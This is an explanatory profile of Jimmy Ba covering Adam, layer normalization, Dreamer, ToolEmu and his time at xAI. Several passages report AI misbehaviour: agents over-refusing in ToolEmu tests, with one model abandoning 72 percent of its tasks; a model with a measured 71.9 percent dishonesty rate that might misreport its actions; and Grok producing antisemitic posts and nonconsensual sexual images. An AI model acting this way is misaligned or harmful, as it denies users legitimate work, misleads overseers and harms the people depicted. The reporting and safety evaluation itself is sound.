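# Jimmy Ba, the Vector Institute and the founding of xAI

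## Who is Jimmy Ba, and what was he known for before xAI?

Jimmy Ba (Jimmy Lei Ba on his early papers) is a machine-learning researcher from the University of Toronto. He and Diederik Kingma wrote the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, which became the standard optimizer in deep learning. An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's parameters during training to reduce its error. In 2023 Ba took leave from his academic posts and founded the AI company xAI with Elon Musk and ten others. He left xAI in February 2026.

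Ba earned all his degrees at the University of Toronto, where he worked with Brendan Frey and Ruslan Salakhutdinov and wrote his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. In October 2017 the Vector Institute (2017) announced him as one of ten new faculty members. He was to spend a year as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT before joining Vector and becoming an assistant professor of computer science at Toronto in August 2018. CIFAR's profile page, *Jimmy Ba*, dates his appointment as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair to 2018 and lists a 2023 Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scientists.

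The Vector Institute is a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto, founded in 2017. Most of its faculty also hold university posts, as Ba did. Toronto Life's *The Godfather of AI Is a Torontonian* put its early funding at $100 million from governments and $80 million from companies such as Google, Uber and Air Canada. Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are publicly funded research positions meant to attract leading AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. They are part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the national programme led by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. Ba, who had trained in Toronto and could have worked anywhere, was the kind of researcher the programme was meant to keep.

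### Adam, step by step

A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the computer runs a small random batch of data through the network, measures the error and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is how steeply the error rises as that parameter increases. Plain gradient descent then subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a fixed step size. But gradients differ enormously in scale between parameters, so a step size that suits one may work very badly for another. Each gradient is also only a noisy estimate, because it comes from a single batch.

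Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, dealt with this by keeping two running averages for every parameter. The average m follows the gradient g, and the average v follows its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade. The paper's defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand.

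Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early in training. After t steps the weights on the past gradients add up to 1 − βᵗ, where they ought to add up to 1. Dividing by that sum removes the bias:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The parameter θ then moves by the corrected average gradient, divided by the square root of the corrected average square:

θ ← θ − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

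Here α is the step size, 0.001 by default, and ε is a tiny constant (10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero.

If one parameter has a gradient of 10 on the first step of training and another has a gradient of 0.01, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would move them by 0.01 and 0.00001, a thousandfold difference. In Adam, the first parameter gets m = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and v = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Bias correction divides these by 0.1 and 0.001, giving m̂ = 10 and v̂ = 100, so the step is 0.001 × 10 / √100 = 0.001. The step for the second parameter is also about 0.001, because the size of the gradient cancels out. Without bias correction, the ratio would be 1 / √0.1 and the step about 3.16 times too large.

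Suppose the gradient now flips from 10 to −10. The average m becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, or about −0.53 after correction. Squaring removes the sign, so v̂ stays at 100. The next step is only about 0.00005, in the opposite direction. If the gradient had stayed at 10, the parameter would have moved another 0.001.

Kingma and Ba call the ratio m̂ / √v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio, though they admit the term is loose. Its magnitude is close to 1 when successive gradients agree and falls towards 0 when they conflict. Gradients tend to conflict near an optimum, so the steps shrink there without a preset schedule. The ratio also keeps most steps no larger than about α, which makes α fairly easy to choose in advance.

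None of Adam's parts was entirely new. AdaGrad, an earlier optimizer, already scaled steps by past squared gradients, and RMSProp used a running average of them. Adam combined these two ideas with momentum (the average m) and added the bias correction. The original experiments also favored Adam less clearly than its later fame suggests. On an image-recognition network, Kingma and Ba found only a marginal improvement over gradient descent with momentum. They stressed instead that Adam adapted the step sizes of different layers, which people had been setting by hand. Much of Adam's appeal, then and now, is that it works tolerably well with its default settings.

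The Vector Institute's faculty page, *Jimmy Ba*, credits him with having "developed the Adam Optimizer", which leaves out his co-author, Kingma. A footnote in the Adam paper states that the two contributed equally and decided the order of their names by a coin flip over a video call.

### The convergence dispute

Kingma and Ba also gave a proof that Adam converges, but the proof was wrong. It applied to online learning, where the optimizer chooses a point at each step and then receives the loss at that point. The optimizer's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in hindsight, and it converges if its average regret per step goes to zero. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret does so on convex problems (bowl-shaped ones, where every local minimum is a global minimum), at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps.

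The main objection to Adam came from *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, which won a best paper award in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The current text (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) traces the error in Adam's convergence proof to an assumption that the effective step size never grows. It can grow, because v, a running average of squared gradients, gives less and less weight to older gradients. The paper then gives a simple problem on which Adam fails. A single parameter x may range from −1 to 1. On every third step the loss is Cx, with C larger than 2, and on the other two steps it is −x. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best point is −1, but Adam ends at +1, the worst point available.

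The case C = 3 shows why. Reddi and colleagues switch momentum off (β₁ = 0) and set β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), here 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, the rare gradient of 3, which carries the important information, moves x by only about 1.05 step sizes towards −1, because dividing by √v removes nearly all its extra size. The two gradients of −1 outweigh it, moving x by about 0.76 and 0.97 step sizes the other way, for a net drift of 0.68 towards +1 in every cycle. Nobody uses a β₂ anywhere near 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed pair of decay rates with β₁ below the square root of β₂, which includes the defaults, there is a problem on which Adam fails.

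"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" proposed AMSGrad, a version of Adam that divides by the square root of the largest v (the running average of squared gradients) seen so far, so that the effective step size cannot grow again. AMSGrad has a convergence guarantee, but it has never replaced Adam.

In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different reply that leaves Adam unchanged. They point out that Reddi and colleagues fix the decay rates and then choose a problem on which Adam fails, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then tune the decay rates. For a fixed class of problems, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₂ is above some threshold and β₁ is below √β₂. The threshold rises as the batches get smaller. If β₂ is too low, Adam can diverge to infinity even on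 a fixed problem, so they advise raising β₂ when training goes badly. Consistent with the theory, in 2,500 small trials on two image datasets the error was about 1.4 times larger in a region where both decay rates were small.

This is a good reply, but it guarantees less than the original theorem did. Adam reaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero, or only gets near one if the gradients from different batches keep differing. That point may not be the best one. The threshold also depends on the problem, so the user still has to find it by trial and error.

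*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) strengthens the counterexample by removing the condition on β₁. It shows that a slope only slightly above 2 on every third step is enough to keep Adam from converging with any fixed pair of decay rates. It too fixes the decay rates before choosing the problem, so it is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem. If the slope is 2 + δ, the average regret settles at 2δ/3, which is small because the argument works only for small δ. AdamW and Muon, the two optimizers now competing to replace Adam, fail on the same example, so it gives no reason to switch to either.

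Heilman and Mohanty list the published Adam settings of four well-known language models. Google's BERT used decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, while OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used 0.9 and 0.95. All four fall in the range where, by the 2018 theorem, Adam fails on some problem, but language modelling is evidently not such a problem.

### Adam, AdamW and Muon in 2025 and 2026

ICLR gave the Adam paper its Test of Time award in 2025, ten years after the paper appeared there. ICLR (2025) called it "the default optimizer for countless state-of-the-art models". Zhang and colleagues report over 230,000 Google Scholar citations as of December 2025. Heilman and Mohanty wrote in July 2026 of nearly 250,000, without giving a source. Few scientific papers have more, and xAI drew on the paper's fame when it presented its founding team.

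When most laboratories say Adam today, they mean AdamW, a variant by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter. It changes how the optimizer handles weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The older method adds the shrinkage to the gradient. Adam then divides the shrinkage by √v too, so parameters with large gradients shrink less than the user intended. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately, at the same rate for all parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, tells readers never to train a language model with plain Adam.

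The same handbook calls Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, the first serious challenger to AdamW in nearly a decade. Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of unrelated numbers, while Muon treats them as a matrix. It takes the running average of the gradient matrix and approximately orthogonalizes it, so that a few directions do not dominate the update. Its advocates claim that it reaches the same error in about half as many steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI adopted Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and that DeepSeek switched to it from AdamW for DeepSeek-V4.

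Even these models still use Adam. Muon needs a matrix that acts on the data, and developers usually use AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers), the output layer and single-number parameters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes such a mixture for a set of open Portuguese language models. In a pilot run on about 25 billion tokens (pieces of words), adding Muon cut the step-to-step volatility of the gradients from 0.191 to 0.077. The developers then used Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights, which make up most of such a network, and AdamW for the embeddings and normalization layers.

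Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on the measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small language and vision models, starting each pair of runs from identical parameters. With equal data, Muon did better in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, Muon did better on vision but AdamW did better on language, because Muon's extra matrix arithmetic took over half of the training time. AdamW also depended less on tuning. With one randomly drawn configuration and no further tuning, the expected penalty was 7.52 percent for AdamW and 13.66 percent for Muon. The benchmark did not cover large distributed training runs, where the overhead of the extra arithmetic may be quite different.

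Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that when developers fine-tune a pretrained model for particular uses, Muon's lead over AdamW holds if the model was pretrained on a modest amount of data but becomes a deficit beyond a certain amount. In larger models the reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter. They attribute it to the margin between the score of the correct answer and the scores of the wrong ones, relative to the spread among the wrong ones. In their account, a wider margin makes fine-tuning disrupt less of what the model has learned, and with enough data AdamW produces the wider margin. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) appears from its title to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, so the question remains open. Frontier labs train on a great deal of data, so the reversal would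 matter considerably if it held at their scale.

AdamW is no longer the near-universal choice for pretraining, at least among the Chinese developers who publish their methods, but it is still the baseline that everyone else usually compares against.

### Layer normalization, Dreamer and ToolEmu

Besides Adam, Ba helped develop layer normalization, which is also routinely used in deep learning. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) addresses another cause of slow training. When one layer's outputs shift, the next layer's inputs shift together, and that layer has to keep readjusting. An existing remedy, batch normalization, rescales each neuron's input by its mean and spread over a batch of training examples, but it works badly with small batches and is awkward to use in recurrent networks, which read sequences of varying length. Layer normalization instead uses the mean and spread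 across all the neurons in a layer, for one example at a time.

If three neurons receive inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.82, and the normalized inputs are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Inputs of 10, 20 and 30 give the same result. Each neuron then multiplies its normalized input by a gain and adds an offset, both learned in training, so the network can restore a different scale where that helps. Each example is normalized independently, so the method works with a batch of one and performs the same computation in training and in use. In a test that matched images with captions, the correct caption ranked first 48.5 percent of the time, a modest gain from 46.6 percent. The method has lasted, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats layer-normalization parameters as an ordinary part of a language model.

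The Dreamer agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Danijar Hafner was the lead author of the series and Ba was a co-author. Trial and error in the real environment is slow, so a Dreamer agent learns a "world model", a neural network that predicts the result of an action and the reward it will bring. The agent then practises inside that model. One network (the actor) proposes actions, another (the critic) estimates the long-run reward, and both learn from thousands of predicted sequences. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent saw only images. Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best agent without a world model needed 100 million steps to reach 786.

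DreamerV2 followed in 2020. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), it was the first agent with a world model to reach human level on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. The third generation appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, when Ba was already at xAI. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, whereas earlier methods usually needed retuning for each new kind of task. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without copying human play. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor.

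By 2023 Ba's group was also working on language models. That year he co-wrote ToolEmu with first author Yangjun Ruan and several others. ToolEmu tests how language-model agents behave when they can use tools such as a bank account or a door lock. Testing an unproven agent on real accounts would be dangerous, and building a realistic copy of every tool would take a lot of work. ToolEmu instead uses one language model to simulate the tools' responses to the agent's actions, and another to review the record and score it for safety and helpfulness.

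*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), which used the test for a later experiment, reports that it has 144 cases, 36 sets of tools and 9 types of risk. In these cases, the user means no harm but has left something out. For example, an agent asked to give Alice Smith access for a delivery may let a stranger into the house if it does not check which Alice Smith the user means. The simulator can also set up circumstances that make such a mistake more likely.

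Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models from 2024 and 2025 through the test and scored their safety from 0 to 3. Without special instructions, scores ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B to 1.78 for GPT-5. Telling the agents to stop whenever they could not rule out harm raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it abandoned 72 percent of the tasks to get there. Its helpfulness hardly fell, as much because it started at only about 1 out of 3 as because stopping worked well. Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 models tested, also judged the results. The models are now old and their scores are of historical interest, but the design is still relevant because companies have since given agents access to real email and real money.

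## What part did Ba play in founding and running xAI?

Ba was one of the eleven people who founded xAI with Musk. By early 2025 he was leading its research, and press reports also credit him with safety and enterprise work. Later that year he reportedly lost many of his duties. xAI has said little about who did what, so the evidence comes mostly from launch events and journalists' accounts of its organization charts.

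### The founding

Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, traced the company to a March 2023 filing in Nevada, in which Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI. That month Musk also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and of a competing AI startup, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing such a letter while speeding up one's own effort. In April the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Musk was talking to investors in Tesla and SpaceX about funding an AI startup. He had also bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it.

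Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. On its website, the company said its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe" and listed Musk and eleven other men. Seven of the eleven had worked at Google or its laboratory DeepMind: Igor Babuschkin, Zihang Dai, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu and Guodong Zhang. Kyle Kosic had been at OpenAI, Greg Yang at Microsoft and Ross Nordeen at Tesla, and Ba came from the University of Toronto. Metz and McBride called Ba one of the best-known hires and quoted Deval Pandya, an engineering director at the Vector Institute, as saying Ba "has a unique brain". Ba's department chair and Vector's website confirmed that he was on leave.

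xAI was four months old and had no product to show, so its website pointed to its founders' earlier work. The site, as quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk's new AI company aims to understand the true nature*, credited the team with "some of the most widely used methods in the field" and gave four examples: Adam, layer normalization, batch normalization and the discovery of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network). Ba had co-written the papers that introduced the first two. None of his co-authors on those papers was on the team, so xAI could claim those two methods only through him.

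How Musk recruited Ba is unknown. Ba's only hint is in his farewell post of February 2026, where he thanked Musk "for bringing us together on this incredible journey" (reprinted in Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell*, 2026). That suggests Musk assembled the team, but it doesn't show when he approached Ba or what he offered. EqualOcean's *Grok 3 Released* mentions that Wu had been Ba's student. That connection may have helped with recruitment, but it is not evidence that either man brought in the other.

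Two days after the announcement, the founders introduced themselves in a live audio discussion on Twitter. Readwise hosts a machine transcript with errors, including "Baugh" for Ba's surname and "CFO" for his CIFAR chair. After Musk told the team to brag a little, Ba said that his research had touched on every aspect of deep learning and supplied many building blocks of modern transformers, the networks behind language models. He said his long-term ambition was to build "general purpose problem solving machines" that would help humanity with its hardest challenges, and that this fitted xAI's aims well. He spoke about capability and usefulness but did not mention safety, whereas Kosic included it among the problems he hoped xAI's engineers could work on.

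### Ba's job, from Grok 3 to Grok 4

*xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023), the first published list of xAI's managers, left Ba out. Compiled for Fortune in November 2023, it included the other ten co-founders, two later hires and a board consisting of Musk and Birchall. The omission is weak evidence about Ba's role, because Beltran relied heavily on LinkedIn profiles and many of the entries give no duties beyond "member of technical staff". xAI probably had little formal hierarchy at that stage.

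Ba's role is clearer from February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reports that the company presented the model in a livestream as "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2". Ba appeared with Musk, Wu and Babuschkin, and Creative Collaboration's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 and ‘Deep Search’ tool* (2025) says the three researchers discussed the model's reasoning, speed and increased training in detail. *The Birth of Grok-3*, in the Sri Lankan magazine Business Today (unrelated to the Indian magazine that reprinted Ba's farewell), describes Ba as "leading the research", Babuschkin as lead engineer and Wu as part of the reasoning team.

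The Sri Lankan article is a dramatized retelling that includes gasps from the crowd, so its quotations may not be exact. In its version, Ba said that training had used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors on which companies train AI models). He also introduced DeepSearch, a tool that reads web sources, checks them against one another and writes an answer, and compared it to having an army of interns.

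At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, Ba spoke about reinforcement learning, the subject of his earlier work on the Dreamer agents. xAI used it differently in Grok 4, to train a language model. Such a model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it writes out its reasoning as it works through problems, and rewards for good answers make the reasoning that produced them more likely in future. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI also trained Grok 4 to use certain tools, which it had not done with Grok 3.

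Buntz (2025) reports in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* that xAI had expanded its supercomputer, Colossus, to 200,000 GPUs. Ba said this allowed ten times more compute for reinforcement learning than any rival model had received. But Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the tenfold figure as a comparison with xAI's own spending. This more modest claim is also more believable, because xAI knew its own budget and rivals rarely publish theirs.

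Wu said that much of the extra compute since Grok 3 had gone into reasoning. Ba also presented the new voice mode and said the team had wanted "something more calm, smooth, more natural". He spoke about products as well as research at both launches, and was evidently one of the few people Musk trusted to explain Grok in public. According to Business Insider, Ba reported directly to Musk.

The fullest descriptions of Ba's job appeared only when he left. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, wrote that he "led research and safety efforts", and Oreskovic (2026), in *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*, that he "had led research and safety teams". Both were writing for Fortune, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate outlets. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* adds "enterprise initiatives", presumably products for business customers, and credits Ba with research that underpinned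 key elements of Grok. If that research is Adam and layer normalization, it also underpins most rival models. Ba's own technical contribution to Grok is hard to identify from the outside because xAI disclosed little about how it built the later versions.

### How the job shrank

The first group Ba was reported to have lost oversaw xAI's AI tutors, who write, label and grade the data used to train Grok. Business Insider, relying on an organization chart and unnamed people, reported that the group was responsible for more than a thousand tutors and passed from Ba to Diego Pasini in September 2025. It was probably the largest part of Ba's job by headcount, though not necessarily the most important to him as a researcher.

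The change came during a large layoff. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), also citing Business Insider, reported that xAI dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team on Friday 12 September. The company told staff it was cutting generalist tutors, and it planned to increase the number of specialist tutors tenfold. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post on X about its open positions. By the following Monday, Pasini was leading a meeting of the remaining staff. Futurism described him as a college student who finished high school in 2023 and had been at xAI for less than a year.

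Business Insider is the only known source for the claim that Ba had run this group, but another source supports the claim about Pasini's new job. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), an organization chart compiled for the technology publication The Information, shows Pasini in charge of both the tutors and Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, in February 2026.

Business Insider also reported that Wu and Zhang divided other duties of Ba's between them late in 2025. *xAI*, an earlier chart published by The Information in November 2025, described Wu and Zhang as two of the most important figures at the company and noted that Musk had promoted both that year (Wayt, 2025). This makes Business Insider's report more plausible, but the promotions alone don't show whose work the two took over.

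The transfers may have been a judgement on Ba, but managers across xAI were gaining and losing teams at the time. The Information found that Musk had begun paying closer attention to the company in 2025, pushing staff to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this led to "frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings" on the teams building its models and products. The tutoring group was also moving from general to specialist work, which would have been a natural time to replace its head.

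The descriptions of Ba as head of research and safety appeared in February 2026, after the reported transfers, and give no dates for the role. They may describe his job when his responsibilities were greatest rather than the job he held when he left.

### What "led safety" meant

No known source ties Ba personally to xAI's safety framework or to its handling of the Grok scandals of 2025 and 2026. Some involvement would be unsurprising given his reported title, but the title does not show what he wrote, approved or opposed, or whether he could have delayed a release. At xAI, "safety" also covered at least two different jobs: assessing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and controlling the text and images Grok produced for millions of people on X.

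Musk himself had set out the company's general approach in the July 2023 discussion, when he said the safest AI would be one that was "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Such an AI, he argued, would want to keep humanity because humanity is much more interesting than lifeless planets. He distrusted programming a morality into AI because he thought someone could invert it. A weakness of his argument is that being interesting is not much protection, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. At the Grok 4 launch two years later, Musk again named truth-seeking as the most important thing for AI safety.

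xAI also had an outside adviser from the start. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. He told reporters that he was taking a salary of only $1 so as to have no "incentive to limit my criticism", according to the Press Herald. This gave him independence but no evident power over xAI's decisions.

In May 2024 xAI and fifteen other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models. xAI published a draft risk framework, *RMF Draft* (2025), in February 2025. It covered malicious use and loss of control, but applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI said it would release an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed its 10 May deadline, as the watchdog group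 The Midas Project had pointed out.

xAI published the finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August, more than three months late. Grok 4 had launched in the meantime without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's safety tests. xAI (2025) kept the two categories of risk in the new framework and promised "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" for managing them.

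AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called one of those thresholds "crazy". To judge the risk of losing control of a model, xAI used MASK, a test of whether a model will assert what it does not believe when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. xAI counted the risk as acceptable if the model was dishonest less than half the time. That threshold is lenient, and even a low score would not rule out loss of control, because an honest model might still resist correction or take unauthorized actions. AI Lab Watch did say that the plans for transparency and outside review, including one to assess how xAI used AI internally, were better than nothing.

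xAI exceeded even this limit almost at once. A coda to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records that a week later the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. The model card defended the release on two grounds. The model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The first is a fair reason to worry less about misuse. The second is less convincing as an answer to loss of control, since a coding agent takes actions on a computer, often with little supervision, and a dishonest one could misreport what it had done.

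xAI was not unusual in having a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies that December. On 31 December xAI (2025) replaced its own with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which also covers "catastrophic risk" as defined in California's new law on frontier AI. The next known version, from xAI (2026), is dated June, after Ba had gone. It concentrates on help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and humans' ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

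Shortly before the Grok 4 launch, Grok published antisemitic posts on X in which it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was aware of the "inappropriate posts" and was removing them. Musk blamed users, writing in a reply that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that xAI was dealing with the problem (Engadget, *Elon Musk spent almost an hour talking about Grok*, 2025). He did not mention the posts during the launch.

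eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* offers a different explanation, that Musk's own interventions to make Grok "less woke" had briefly led it to support extreme positions. The two accounts are compatible, since a model with looser restrictions is easier for users to provoke. Both concern decisions about Grok's tone and limits, and the only person either account names is Musk. Ba shared the stage with him that week, which made him a public face of Grok but does not show that he had a hand in its behaviour on X.

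Late in 2025, users flooded X with sexual images of real people that Grok had generated without their consent. Nolan also reports allegations of sexualized images of children. Officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and several Asian countries called for stricter action, or for a temporary ban until Grok had better safeguards. After some delay, xAI said it had updated Grok to block such images. If Business Insider's dates are right, Wu and Zhang had taken over part of Ba's work by then, and it is unclear whether the part he kept included safety.

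## Why did Ba leave xAI, and what has happened since?

Ba gave no specific reason for leaving. He announced his departure on X on Tuesday 10 February 2026, hours after another co-founder, Tony Wu, announced his. He thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team" (quoted in Nolan). According to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), he also described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they can use. He predicted that AI systems would soon be improving themselves. He said of his own plans that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture".

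That phrase, a joke for people who train neural networks, is the closest Ba came to giving a reason. Gradients steer training, so he presumably meant that he wanted to rethink his own direction. That is consistent with a new project, a falling-out with Musk or a polite exit after being pushed. The friendly tone is weak evidence too, because Musk reportedly hoped to take the company public within months and a co-founder had little to gain from criticizing it.

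### The reported causes

The Financial Times gave the explanation closest to Ba's own work. It reported tensions over demands for better models and said leaders had overpromised to Musk. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) mentions Ba by name, saying he resigned "reportedly amid tensions over demands to improve model performance". Nolan is more cautious, calling the exact reasons for the departures "unclear" and describing the tensions as company-wide. According to the Financial Times report that Nolan cites, Musk was frustrated partly because xAI's "companion" chatbots had attracted less use than he expected.

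This is the best-supported explanation. Ba led research, so demands for better models would have fallen partly on him, and he had reportedly lost some of his duties the previous autumn. But neither Nolan nor The Next Web names anyone who saw a dispute between Ba and Musk, and "amid" does not mean "because of". The remark about overpromising describes a group, and Ba's seniority is not evidence that he belonged to it.

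In *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, Wayt saw the departures of Wu and Ba as typical of Musk's companies. When Musk concentrates on a problem, Wayt wrote, he either fires people or "makes their lives so miserable they quit", and that "seems to have been the case again this week". Wayt inferred this from Musk's record, and the same explanation would fit almost any executive who left one of his companies.

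The merger with SpaceX is one possible explanation for the departures across xAI. On 2 February, eight days before Ba's post, SpaceX acquired xAI in an all-stock deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk presented the deal as a step towards data centers in orbit. Skeptics pointed out that it also solved xAI's funding problem, since the company earned very little and needed billions for chips and electricity. Some co-founders may have disliked seeing their independent laboratory become part of a rocket company, but four of them had left before the merger, and no known statement by Ba connects it with his exit.

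Musk said he had planned the changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, cites a New York Times report of a February staff meeting at which Musk said some employees suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. That week, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews, he divided xAI into four teams to work on Grok, coding, images and Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any white-collar job. If Musk's remark applied to Ba, Ba's exit was at least partly Musk's decision. Musk was in a position to know, but he was speaking of departures in general, and he had an interest in making them look orderly because a stock-market listing was ahead.

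Musk was much harsher a month later. In a post on Thursday 12 March, quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. The Next Web dates the remark to 13 March and adds that Musk conceded that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. His criticism of the company reflects on Ba as its former head of research, but also on Musk, who had run xAI from the beginning and kept rearranging its managers. It also weakens his February account, because a company passing normally from one stage to the next should not need rebuilding.

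A lawsuit filed in June 2026 describes a different conflict, over safety. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. He also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

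These are Kim's claims in a suit for damages, with no known ruling or public reply from Ba. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. Days before he sued, Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was xAI's outside adviser. If a court upheld the claims, they would be the most direct evidence so far of how Ba handled safety at xAI, but they would not explain his departure. The alleged firing came five months before Ba left, and Reuters reported no allegation that Musk removed him because of it.

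### The eleven exits

Ba was the sixth of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave xAI. Headlines that week said half the founding team had gone, a figure that includes Musk among twelve founders. Kyle Kosic was the first to leave, and his exit went almost unnoticed until Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, found it on his LinkedIn profile. Accounts of some later exits differ slightly.

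| Co-founder | Left | Details and disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | April 2024 | Returned to OpenAI. Mathews gives April; Nolan gives mid-2024. |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Left to start an investment firm. The Decoder calls it an AI safety fund. |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Cited his health. DoNews reports that he stayed on as an informal adviser. |
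| Tony Wu | 9 or 10 February 2026 | Nolan gives Monday the 9th; Wayt gives early Tuesday. Time zones may account for the difference. |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | |
| Toby Pohlen | Late February 2026 | DoNews reported it on 27 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez counts only two February exits, but Wu, Ba and Pohlen make three. |
| Zihang Dai | By mid-March 2026 | No exact date. The count in Quiroz-Gutierrez implies the week of 9 March. |
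| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Oversaw image generation, according to Bloomberg. |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led pretraining. DoNews reported his exit on 26 March. |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | The last to go, according to The Next Web. |

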